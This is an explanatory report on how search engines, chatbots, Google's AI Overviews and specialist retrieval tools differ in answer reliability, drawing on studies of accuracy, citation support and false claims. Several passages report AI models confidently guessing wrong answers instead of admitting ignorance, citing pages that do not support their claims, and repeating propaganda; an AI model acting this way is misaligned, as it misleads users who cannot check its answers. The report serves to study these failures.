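# AI Assistants, Search Engines and Retrieval Tools: Which Gives Reliable Answers to Which Questions

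## The tools, the kinds of question and what makes an answer reliable

People can now put a question to a search engine, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, or a system that answers from a chosen collection of documents. A search engine may also show a machine-written answer above its links. All of these accept a question in ordinary words and return something that can look like an answer, but they leave very different amounts of work to the person asking. That work consists of finding documents that might hold the answer, reading them, and judging which to believe. For most of the web's history, search engines found the documents and people did the rest. The newer tools also read the documents and do much of the judging.

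The newer tools run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. A model can answer from what it learned in training or from documents supplied with the question. Fetching relevant documents first and having a model answer from them is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

| Tool | What comes back | Who finds | Who reads | Who judges |
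|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | A ranked list of pages | The engine | The user | The user |
| Language model answering from memory | A written answer | Nobody, at the time of asking | Nobody, at the time of asking | The user, with only the answer to go on |
| Assistant with search | A written answer, usually with links | The assistant, with queries it writes itself | The assistant | Mostly the assistant; the user can open the links |
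| AI summary | A written answer above the search results | The search engine | The engine's language model | Mostly the model; the user has its links and the ordinary results |
| Specialist retrieval tool | A written answer from a chosen collection, such as medical literature or case law | The people who built the collection, then the tool's search within it | The tool's language model | The builders vet the sources; the user, often a professional, weighs the answer |

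*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) places AI Overviews, Google's AI summaries, closer to RAG than to a chatbot, because a version of Google's Gemini model writes them from web pages and works alongside Google's ranking system. The summaries still look much like a chatbot's reply.

### One question through five tools

Suppose someone asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" Lisinopril is a common blood-pressure drug, and the usual advice is caution because ibuprofen can weaken its effect and strain the kidneys. The risk to the kidneys is higher for people who also take a diuretic, or "water tablet". This person takes one but doesn't think to mention it.

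A search engine returns links, perhaps to a health service, a drug-information site, a pharmacy's blog and a forum. The person has to pick one, open it and scroll down to the part on interactions, which takes a few minutes, and they may pick the forum. But they see the whole passage as its publisher wrote it, so they may notice a line about water tablets and recognise that it applies to them.

A language model answering from memory produces a paragraph in seconds. The paragraph is probably right, because many texts discuss this pair of drugs. But it isn't drawn from a specific page, so if it includes a safe dose, the person cannot see where the number came from. They also learn about diuretics only if the answer mentions them.

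Users see less of the process when an assistant searches for them than when they use a search engine. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into three steps. The assistant decides whether to search, writes short queries (typically two to four per prompt, depending on the chatbot), and composes a reply from the results and the model's own memory. The reply presents material from both sources in the same confident prose. Amani and colleagues found that some claims came from pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited, and that claims with no basis in the results were often poor on facts. However, the user can add a detail such as "I also take a water tablet" and get a revised answer, which a list of links does not allow.

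Whether an AI summary appears depends partly on how the search is worded. When Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches through Google in March and April 2026, 34 of the 35 that began with "can" brought up an AI Overview, compared with 3.4% of two-word searches. Someone who types "ibuprofen lisinopril" may well get a plain list of links. Half of the sample was about sport, so the contrast may be smaller for drugs. The summary also does more than condense the links below it, since almost 30% of the sites that the Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

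A specialist tool built on medical literature would answer from trials, guidelines and drug labels, with a reference for each statement. It has a fair chance of mentioning the diuretic, since doctors have written a lot about that combination. The answer may use terms like "ACE inhibitor" (the class of drug that includes lisinopril) without explaining them, and the tool can't answer questions outside its collection, such as which nearby pharmacy is open.

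### What "ChatGPT versus Google" used to mean

Products do not divide as neatly as the rows of the table. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, current in 2026, web search is available on every listed ChatGPT plan and to people who have not signed in, and it may start without the user choosing it. But a product with search does not always use it. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models through their developer interfaces, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Any given question put to "an assistant with search" may therefore be answered from memory.

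Search engines have moved the other way. It has become common to say that most search pages now carry an AI summary, but the figures vary enormously with the searches counted:

- Xu and colleagues saw an AI Overview on 13.7% of their trending searches, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.
- Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives estimates for all Google queries from two analytics firms, 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush. Similarweb's figure had been about 15% not long before.
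- *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports Overviews for 97% of its 499 English test queries on Google. On the Chinese search engine Baidu, English queries produced a summary only 4% of the time.

So the claim holds for questions but, on these estimates, not quite for searches in general. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which covers searches from March 2025, also found that summaries appeared more often for longer queries, questions and full sentences. People who compare a chatbot with Google by typing in full questions are therefore the most likely to be comparing it with something similar.

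Some products don't fit a single row. Google's AI Mode is a chatbot inside the search engine. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026) reports more than a billion monthly users worldwide. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) puts it at 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data, so it has many users but is still a small part of Google. OpenAI says ChatGPT's "deep research" mode plans and runs a series of searches and writes a report from them.

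In 2023, a paper comparing "ChatGPT" with "Google" could mean a chatbot that looked nothing up and a search engine that only listed links. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) gave 48 people a chatbot of this kind, which ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's developer interface. Another 47 people got a copy of Google's results page with at most ten links to a page and no written answer. *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge* (Selker and Wu, 2025) made a similar comparison between ChatGPT 3.5 and Google without its AI answers, with a handful of prospective car buyers. The results are still relevant when an assistant answers without searching or a search returns only links. But few people now use either tool in that form, so the studies cannot settle which product is better today.

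### Kinds of question

Even in 2023, no one tool was better for every question. Xu, Feng and Chen asked participants to name the first woman in space, find five websites for booking a particular flight, and fact-check three statements from a news article. The chatbot group did well on the straightforward question and badly on the fact-check.

Sorting searches by purpose goes back to 2002, when Broder, in *A taxonomy of web search*, challenged the standard assumption that everyone who types a query wants information. Broder, who had worked at the early search engine AltaVista, proposed three classes. Someone making a navigational query wants to reach a particular site ("Greyhound Bus"). Someone making an informational query wants to learn something that one or more pages contain ("Scoville heat units"). A transactional query is a step towards doing something, such as shopping or downloading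 a file. From 400 queries in AltaVista's log, Broder estimated that 20% were navigational, 48% informational and 30% transactional, but admitted that guessing a person's intent from a query is "usually a wild guess". A user survey gave a different split, with an estimated 39% informational. The lasting practical point is that each class calls for a different sort of result. A navigational query usually has one right answer, so a well-written paragraph about Greyhound's history would not help someone looking for the company's site.

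Later lists have expanded to cover chatbots. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, read 1,193 public conversations with AI systems and sorted the requests into 57 types. Many of these, such as drafting text or making small talk, don't involve looking anything up. They argue that lists made for keyword searches miss the way people add background, correct misunderstandings and change their aims as they go. *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (2026) bases its categories on the task behind a request and the type of answer the person expects. The categories from Search Arena, a dataset of conversations with search-equipped models, are closer to Broder's. The version reproduced in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) includes factual lookup, information synthesis, analysis and recommendation.

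These lists sort questions by what the person wants. Whether a tool gets the answer right also depends on how many texts contain it and how quickly it goes out of date, and "factual lookup" puts the capital of France in the same box as this morning's petrol price. For comparing tools it helps to split things more finely:

- **Well-known stable fact.** Who was the first woman in space?
- **Obscure fact.** In what year did a particular village school close?
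- **Changing fact**, which includes news, prices and rules. What does a visa for Vietnam cost now?
- **Finding a particular document or quotation.** Where is the judgment in a case, or who first wrote a certain sentence?
- **Checking a doubtful claim.** Did the minister really say what the post says?
- **Comparing options.** Which of two family cars is cheaper to run?
- **Advice on one's own case.** Should I, with my other tablets, take this painkiller?
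- **Understanding a topic.** Why do interest rates affect house prices?

Most of these kinds of question are subdivisions of Broder's informational class. Finding a document is close to his navigational class, and shopping and downloading are not covered. The same question can belong to different kinds depending on who asks it. The ibuprofen question looks like one about a well-known, stable fact, and for many people it is, but the person with the water tablet needs advice on their own case, which can't be seen from the words they typed.

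### Three measures of a reliable answer

Researchers use "reliable" for three different things, and a headline about one of them often gets read as a finding about another.

The most common measure is how often the tool answers correctly on its own. Researchers give it a fixed set of questions and mark the replies. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the score depends on the format of the answers. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then had people work through the same questions in conversation with the same models. When the models had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, their scores differed from those of the people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When the models could answer freely, the gap was still 10 points.

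The accuracy of people using a tool is a separate measure from the tool's own accuracy, and it can be far lower. In 2026 Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, reported a trial with 1,298 people in the UK and three models that newer ones have since replaced (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). Given a written medical scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who discussed the same scenarios with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, partly because they left out symptoms and partly because they did not include the model's correct suggestions in their final answers.

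People can also improve on a model's answers. In ChatBench, they sometimes spotted a model's mistakes, and Llama, the weaker model, made more of them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 or 5 points when people used them, depending on whether those people had first tried the question themselves. A large lead on a leaderboard may therefore make little difference to someone choosing a chatbot.

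The remaining measure is whether the person can check the answer. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) measures this by citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. For example, if an answer has three sentences and only the first has citations, two that fully support it and one that is irrelevant, recall is one in three and precision is two in three. Across four AI search products in early 2023, the study found average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, so users' impressions were a poor guide to citation quality.

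A claim that is grounded, or supported in this way by its citations, can still be false if the cited page is wrong, and a true claim can carry an irrelevant citation. In the 2026 crawl of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of claims. In about two thirds of those cases the pages did not mention the point, and in the rest they contradicted it or disagreed among themselves. This rate is not directly comparable with the much worse 2023 figures from Liu and colleagues, who tested each sentence against its own citations, because Xu and colleagues tested each claim against all the pages that the Overview cited.

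A tool can make up for being wrong more often if its answers are easy to check. If a tool is wrong on 5% of questions and gives its users nothing to check against, they may miss all of those errors. If another is wrong on 15% but its users catch two out of three mistakes, they also end up wrong 5% of the time.

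## How each tool goes wrong on different kinds of question

A language model answering from memory is far more likely to name the first woman in space correctly than to give the year in which a village school closed. This is because the school's closing date appeared less often in its training data, not because it is harder to understand.

### Why memory is strong on famous facts

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a model predicts each next word in an enormous collection of text. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct words slightly more probable. Valentina Tereshkova's name follows phrases like "the first woman in space" on many pages, and each of them shifts the parameters in the same direction. The school's closure may appear in only one council notice, which shifts them slightly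 once, while text about other schools and other years shifts them in other directions.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each quiz question, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, got 25% of questions right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

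People who had the background text in front of them did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. The researchers also retrained a smaller model from scratch without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, which is good evidence that repetition in the training data causes the higher accuracy.

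*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) found a similar result using Wikipedia page views to measure fame. GPT-3 scored 19% on the 4,000 least popular of the paper's 14,000 questions, only slightly better than a much smaller model's 16%. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose so slowly with size that they estimated a model would need a quintillion parameters to match people.

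That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in an encyclopedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately what a model has stored and what it can recall when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the passage leading up to a fact and had it supply the missing piece. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions in two wordings and in both directions ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"), and counted a fact as recalled only if the model did well on all of them.

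GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% when they answered at once and 11–12% when they were allowed to "think" (write out intermediate reasoning before answering). Rarity affected recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking narrowed this gap, adding 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

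The old finding therefore still holds, but less strongly. Someone who asks a current model an encyclopedia question, and lets it think, is much more likely to get a correct answer than the 2022 results suggest. But Calderon and colleagues tested nothing rarer than obscure Wikipedia pages, which are still prominent compared with a council notice. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that models still make errors on rare, specialist, cultural and time-bound knowledge even though their average performance has improved.

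### Why the cutoff date is a poor guide

A model that answers without looking anything up has no information about events after its developers collected its training text. Developers usually publish a date for this, the knowledge cutoff, but a model's information can end before that date or extend past it. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's knowledge of a given source often stops at a very different date from the published one, partly because fresh copies of the web contain a lot of old pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports several partial cutoffs within a single model, and gaps of months to years between declared and measured dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that some knowledge may come from a few months after the stated date.

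A model may have learned about a change and still give the old answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the country's local map. Most models that had learned about the reform gave outdated answers to a plain question but updated ones when the question named the reform. For places that the reform had merged into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, did better, and they improved further when told that the date was after the reform. Models probably give outdated answers because decades of text use the old map, though the study did not examine training data.

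People asking about a fee, a rule or an address often don't know that it has changed. They therefore ask without mentioning a change, and a question worded that way is the most likely to bring back the old answer.

### Why a model guesses when it doesn't know

A gap in a model's memory does harm mainly when the model guesses instead of answering "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of co-author Adam Kalai's birthday. When told to give the date only if it knew it, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

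"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a two-part explanation of false answers, and the part about pretraining is a mathematical proof. It shows that any text generator can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, and that the rate at which it generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share of errors should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

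The rule rests on an old idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose one in five sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook is of a species recorded only once. Then about one in five future sightings will probably be of a species not yet in the notebook. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts are missing from it. A model that has to guess a missing birthday has a one in 365 chance of being right. The proof assumes that the training text has no errors and that the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Real text contains mistakes, which add to the model's errors.

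Later training should teach the model to say when it doesn't know. But most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave at most partial credit. Developers choose methods and models partly by such scores.

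A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and the model has a chance *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Abstaining earns zero, so guessing pays only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, 3 points to 75% and 9 points to 90%.

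*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how leaderboards that count only correct answers discourage a simple way to reduce errors. In the experiment, models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. Most users would welcome that change, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would give the model a lower score. The experiment used models that had already been trained, so it is only indirect evidence that such leaderboards cause models to guess more.

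OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, explains that a model can always abstain instead of inventing an answer, although no model will answer everything correctly because some questions have no findable answer. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search turns up nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess will still tend to produce an answer.

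### How retrieval goes wrong

A search can fail before the model reads anything, because the page may not be online or may use different terms from the query. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search for each question, that paragraph contained the answer for only 42% of questions. Their system was simple, so the figure is a poor guide to modern web search. Their finding that a failed search can be worse than none still holds. For 10% of questions, GPT-3 answered correctly from memory but wrongly when given the paragraph, which contained the answer in only 14% of those cases. For another 17%, the paragraph led it to correct a wrong answer, and the paragraph contained the answer in 88% of those cases.

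A retrieval tool can find a page on the right subject that still doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if someone could work out a plausible, definite answer from it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, text that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. In one set of questions that required combining several facts, the supplied text was insufficient more than half the time, even though the set came with its own supporting passages.

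Text counts as sufficient if it yields an answer, even a false one, so a page with last year's visa fee qualifies. Models often repeat what such a page contains. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) found a strong tendency to copy from the supplied text even after the researchers had replaced the correct answer in it with a false one. Mallen and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found the opposite fault, in which models ignored the retrieved text and answered from memory.

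Sometimes a model gets the answer wrong even when it has the right page and the answer is on it. Joren and colleagues saw this in every model they tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced. Some errors came from failing to combine facts from different passages or to do the arithmetic. When these models had enough text to answer the question but didn't answer correctly, they usually gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining.

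Models seem less likely to abstain when they are given any text at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, although GPT-4o's barely changed. Much of this drop is appropriate, since the documents often supplied the answer. But the models also answered many questions for which the text was insufficient, and they got only 35–62% of those right, through memory, inference or luck.

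These faults affect all the tools that search, though not equally. People who read the pages themselves may notice that one is three years old or about a different city called Paris. Those errors are harder to spot in an AI summary or an assistant's reply. A specialist retrieval tool is less likely to return a false page because its sources are vetted, but it can't find the right page for a question its collection doesn't cover.

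### When searching beats memory

A simple formula brings these failures together. Let *r* be the chance that the search finds a useful page, *a* the model's accuracy when it has one, *b* its accuracy when it doesn't, and *m* its accuracy from memory alone. Searching gives more correct answers when

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* > *m*

In practice, *b* can be lower than *m* because a bad page can mislead the model. The two would be equal if the model ignored the useless page and answered from memory.

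Here are two cases with invented numbers:

| Invented case | *m* | *r* | *a* | *b* | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous fact | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.961 |
| An obscure fact | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

For the famous fact, search is right about 96.1% of the time (0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 from good pages, plus 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 from bad ones). Memory is more accurate by less than a percentage point. For the obscure fact, search is right 80% of the time (0.76 + 0.04), which is 50 percentage points better than memory.

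Rearranging the formula shows that searching beats relying on memory when *r* exceeds (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). The search must find a useful page more than 97% of the time for the famous fact, but only 14% of the time for the obscure one. So on these numbers, an unnecessary search reduces accuracy very little, while failing to search when memory is weak reduces it a great deal.

A poor search engine changes the balance between searching and answering from memory. The results from Mallen and colleagues imply an *r* of about 0.42, an *a* of 0.84 and a *b* of 0.10, which gives 41% accuracy with search and 34% from memory. Because bad paragraphs did so much damage, searching selectively worked better. Their "adaptive retrieval" looked things up only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold, and the best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions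 alike. Today's assistants also decide when to search, and Amani and colleagues found that some search far more readily than others.

The values of the letters differ for other kinds of question. When a fact has changed since training, *m* may be close to zero, and a "useful" page must be current. For a doubtful claim, the pages that best match the query may be the ones that repeat the claim. Comparing two cars requires several facts and some arithmetic, so *a* is lower even if every page is good.

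AI assistants answering from memory are surprisingly unreliable when asked for a particular document. Publications tend to appear on many web pages, so the one-off rule would predict few errors, yet invented references have been a well-known problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles, which is a good reason to use a search engine or a library catalogue.

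When users want advice on their own case, even an accurate page can lead to a wrong answer if they leave out a detail, such as the fact that they take a water tablet.

### What the user fails to notice

So far the formula counts wrong answers the same whether or not the user catches them. The rate of undetected errors is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors the user misses.

In another invented comparison, one tool is right 91% of the time, but its users notice only a tenth of its mistakes, perhaps because it gives no sources, so 9% × 0.9 = 8.1% of its answers are undetected errors. The other is right 88% of the time, and its users notice half of its mistakes, so 12% × 0.5 = 6% are undetected errors. The second tool is less accurate but misleads people less often, and this would remain true until its error rate passed 16.2%, if its users still noticed half of its mistakes.

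Abstentions don't add to undetected errors, because anyone who reads "I don't know" can see that the tool has failed to answer. If the 91% tool abstained on two thirds of the questions it now gets wrong, without losing any correct answers, its undetected errors would drop from 8.1% to 2.7%. Its accuracy score would not reflect this improvement, because it would stay at 91%.

The calculation is still a simplification, because it treats correlated quantities as independent. In the data from Mallen and colleagues, GPT-3 answered correctly from memory on about 51% of the questions for which the search found the answer and only 22% of those for which it didn't. Search therefore tended to fail where memory was also weak. Averages over a mixed set of questions hide this, so the formula works best on one kind of question at a time.

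Checking one tool against another has a similar weakness. Two tools that are wrong on 9% and 12% of questions would both be wrong on only about 1% if their mistakes were independent, but could both be wrong on as many as 9% if they relied on the same bad pages. Their agreement would then make an answer seem more reliable than it is.

The share of a tool's errors that people notice depends partly on what they already know. A pharmacist may see at once that a dose is wrong when a patient would not, and people often ask about the things they know least about. Someone who notices an error may still not find the right answer, and a suspicious user will sometimes reject a correct one. Checking also takes time, which may be worth spending on a drug interaction but not on a trivia question.

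## Tests of the tools without users on facts, news and false claims

Researchers have tested the tools on trivia, trending searches, propaganda and passages from news articles, and no tool does best on all of them. Models do much better on hard factual questions when they can search. Chatbots with search have done better than a page of links on recent propaganda. Search engines, AI summaries and chatbots all do worse when the correct answer is "no".

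### Hard facts, from memory and with search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models on separate tests of memory and search. The memory test has 2,104 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The search test has 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps, such as how many solo albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account of 2017 had released before their account reached the top.

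| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Search: right | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 84% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 55% | 73% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% | 10% |

In the remaining cases the model declined to answer. (The "wrong" columns are what is left after subtracting correct answers and refusals, so they include a few replies that the grader couldn't decide on.)

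All 15 models scored higher on the search test, and those that scored lowest from memory tended to have the largest gaps between the two tests. The tests use different questions, so searching may not explain the whole gap. The researchers made both sets of questions hard on purpose. They dropped any memory question that one of five open models could answer, and any search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Gemini 3 Pro's 22% error rate from memory is therefore a poor guide to how often it would be wrong on everyday questions.

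The models rank differently in the "wrong" columns than in the "right" ones. GPT-5 mini gave far fewer right answers from memory than Gemini 3 Pro, but it also gave fewer wrong ones because it declined to answer about two thirds of the questions. Someone who can't check the answers might prefer GPT-5 mini for that reason.

Google produced this leaderboard and graded the answers with its own models, and a Google model ranked first. For the memory test, the researchers compared their grader with a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same.

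In another part of the leaderboard, a model is given a document and has to write a long answer based only on that text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74%, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69%. A specialist retrieval tool that always found the right document could still make mistakes when writing an answer from it.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis has more recent figures on guessing. Its *AA-Omniscience* test has 6,000 questions, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. The firm measures what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that at the test's launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

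A year later, models still varied widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for correct answers, but at its maximum effort setting GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it didn't get right. The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported guessing rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

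A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gave false answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. People often misread it as meaning that more than half of all the model's answers are false. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10 has a rate of 60%, but it has given only six false answers. A model that answers 30 correctly and guesses wrongly on 7 of the other 70 has a rate of 10% and has given seven. Because the rate covers only questions where the model doesn't know the answer, it matters most to people who ask about obscure things.

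### Google's AI Overviews

These leaderboards test models through their developer interfaces, but most people encounter Google's models in the summaries above their search results. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi tested those summaries in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions compiled by OpenAI. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February, after a switch to Gemini 3, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the *Times* report.

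Over the same months the answers became harder to check. The linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. The share of summaries that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to about 40%.

A Google summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, one gave no date, one was vague, and a Wikipedia page gave both years. Another summary stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the Hall's own list, which includes him.

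Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version differ by about three points, so mistakes in the answer key probably matter little. Google's objection to the choice of questions is stronger. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong in screening, so the summaries are probably right more often on ordinary factual questions. The Decoder also points out that the test didn't compare the summaries with ordinary search results, so it can't show whether people would do better by ignoring the summaries.

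The same objection applies to an often repeated estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. It seems to come from applying the 9% error rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year, but many searches bring up no summary, and few are hard trivia questions.

The figures on support are less reliable than those on accuracy. Oumi's checking model was given only the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it could count a claim as unsupported even if the evidence was further down the page. A whole summary failed if one side detail was unsupported. Oumi also used the study to promote its checking software.

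Xu and colleagues had a language model split the AI Overviews from their trending searches into 98,020 single claims and check each one against the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of claims, compared with 67% in Oumi's test. Most of the other 11% were missing from the cited pages, but 4.1% of all claims conflicted with at least one cited page. According to one summary, the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

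Even 11% may be too high, because the researchers could not read posts and videos on social media. If those supported every claim in doubt, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also failed the check only because the cited pages had changed before the crawler reached them.

Unsupported claims tended to appear in the same summaries. About 42% of the summaries had none, but in 2.7% unsupported claims outnumbered supported ones. So a reader who finds one unsupported claim in a summary has good reason to check the rest.

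The study also found that the sites AI Overviews cite are more credible than the search results below them. On a scale from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings of news sites, the cited sites averaged 0.73 and the first-page results 0.61. About half of the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the links in summaries. But the top search result was slightly more credible than the summary's sources for the same searches (0.78 versus 0.74). The summaries have an advantage only when the comparison includes results further down the page, which many people never reach. Claims were also not noticeably better supported when the sources were more credible.

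### Claims that are false

Trivia questions assume that an answer exists, but people also ask about events that never happened, and a good response must say so. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test by NPR, an American broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?" In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

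One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv. It was Russia that had shelled the monastery, and all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that, overall, the chatbots completely failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 replies, or about 7%. The search engines' first pages failed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. The 62 AI summaries failed more often than the ordinary links, though most still corrected the story.

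The results for AI summaries varied a lot by search engine. Google's appeared for all but three of the questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to correct the story, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The average therefore doesn't show that Google's summaries are worse than its links.

NPR also judged links generously. It failed a results page only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with nine misleading links and one fact-check would pass. Someone who opened one of the nine could still be misled, so the chatbots' real advantage may be larger. However, about a quarter of the chatbots' replies did not clearly correct the falsehood, and most of those were muddled rather than complete failures.

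Google's spokesperson objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are "rare" and unlike normal use. That is a fair point about the overall error rate, but it matters less to someone who has just seen one of these stories and wants to know if it is true. The small number of stories is a more serious limit. All 300 results come from 15 stories, so one awkward story could account for several failures.

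The results look far better than those of NewsGuard's audit a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims had doubled in a year, as they gained web access and declined fewer questions. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. If the remaining replies were corrections, corrections rose from 51% to 65%. Among questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, so nearly half of the overall rise from 18% to 35% came from answering questions they used to decline.

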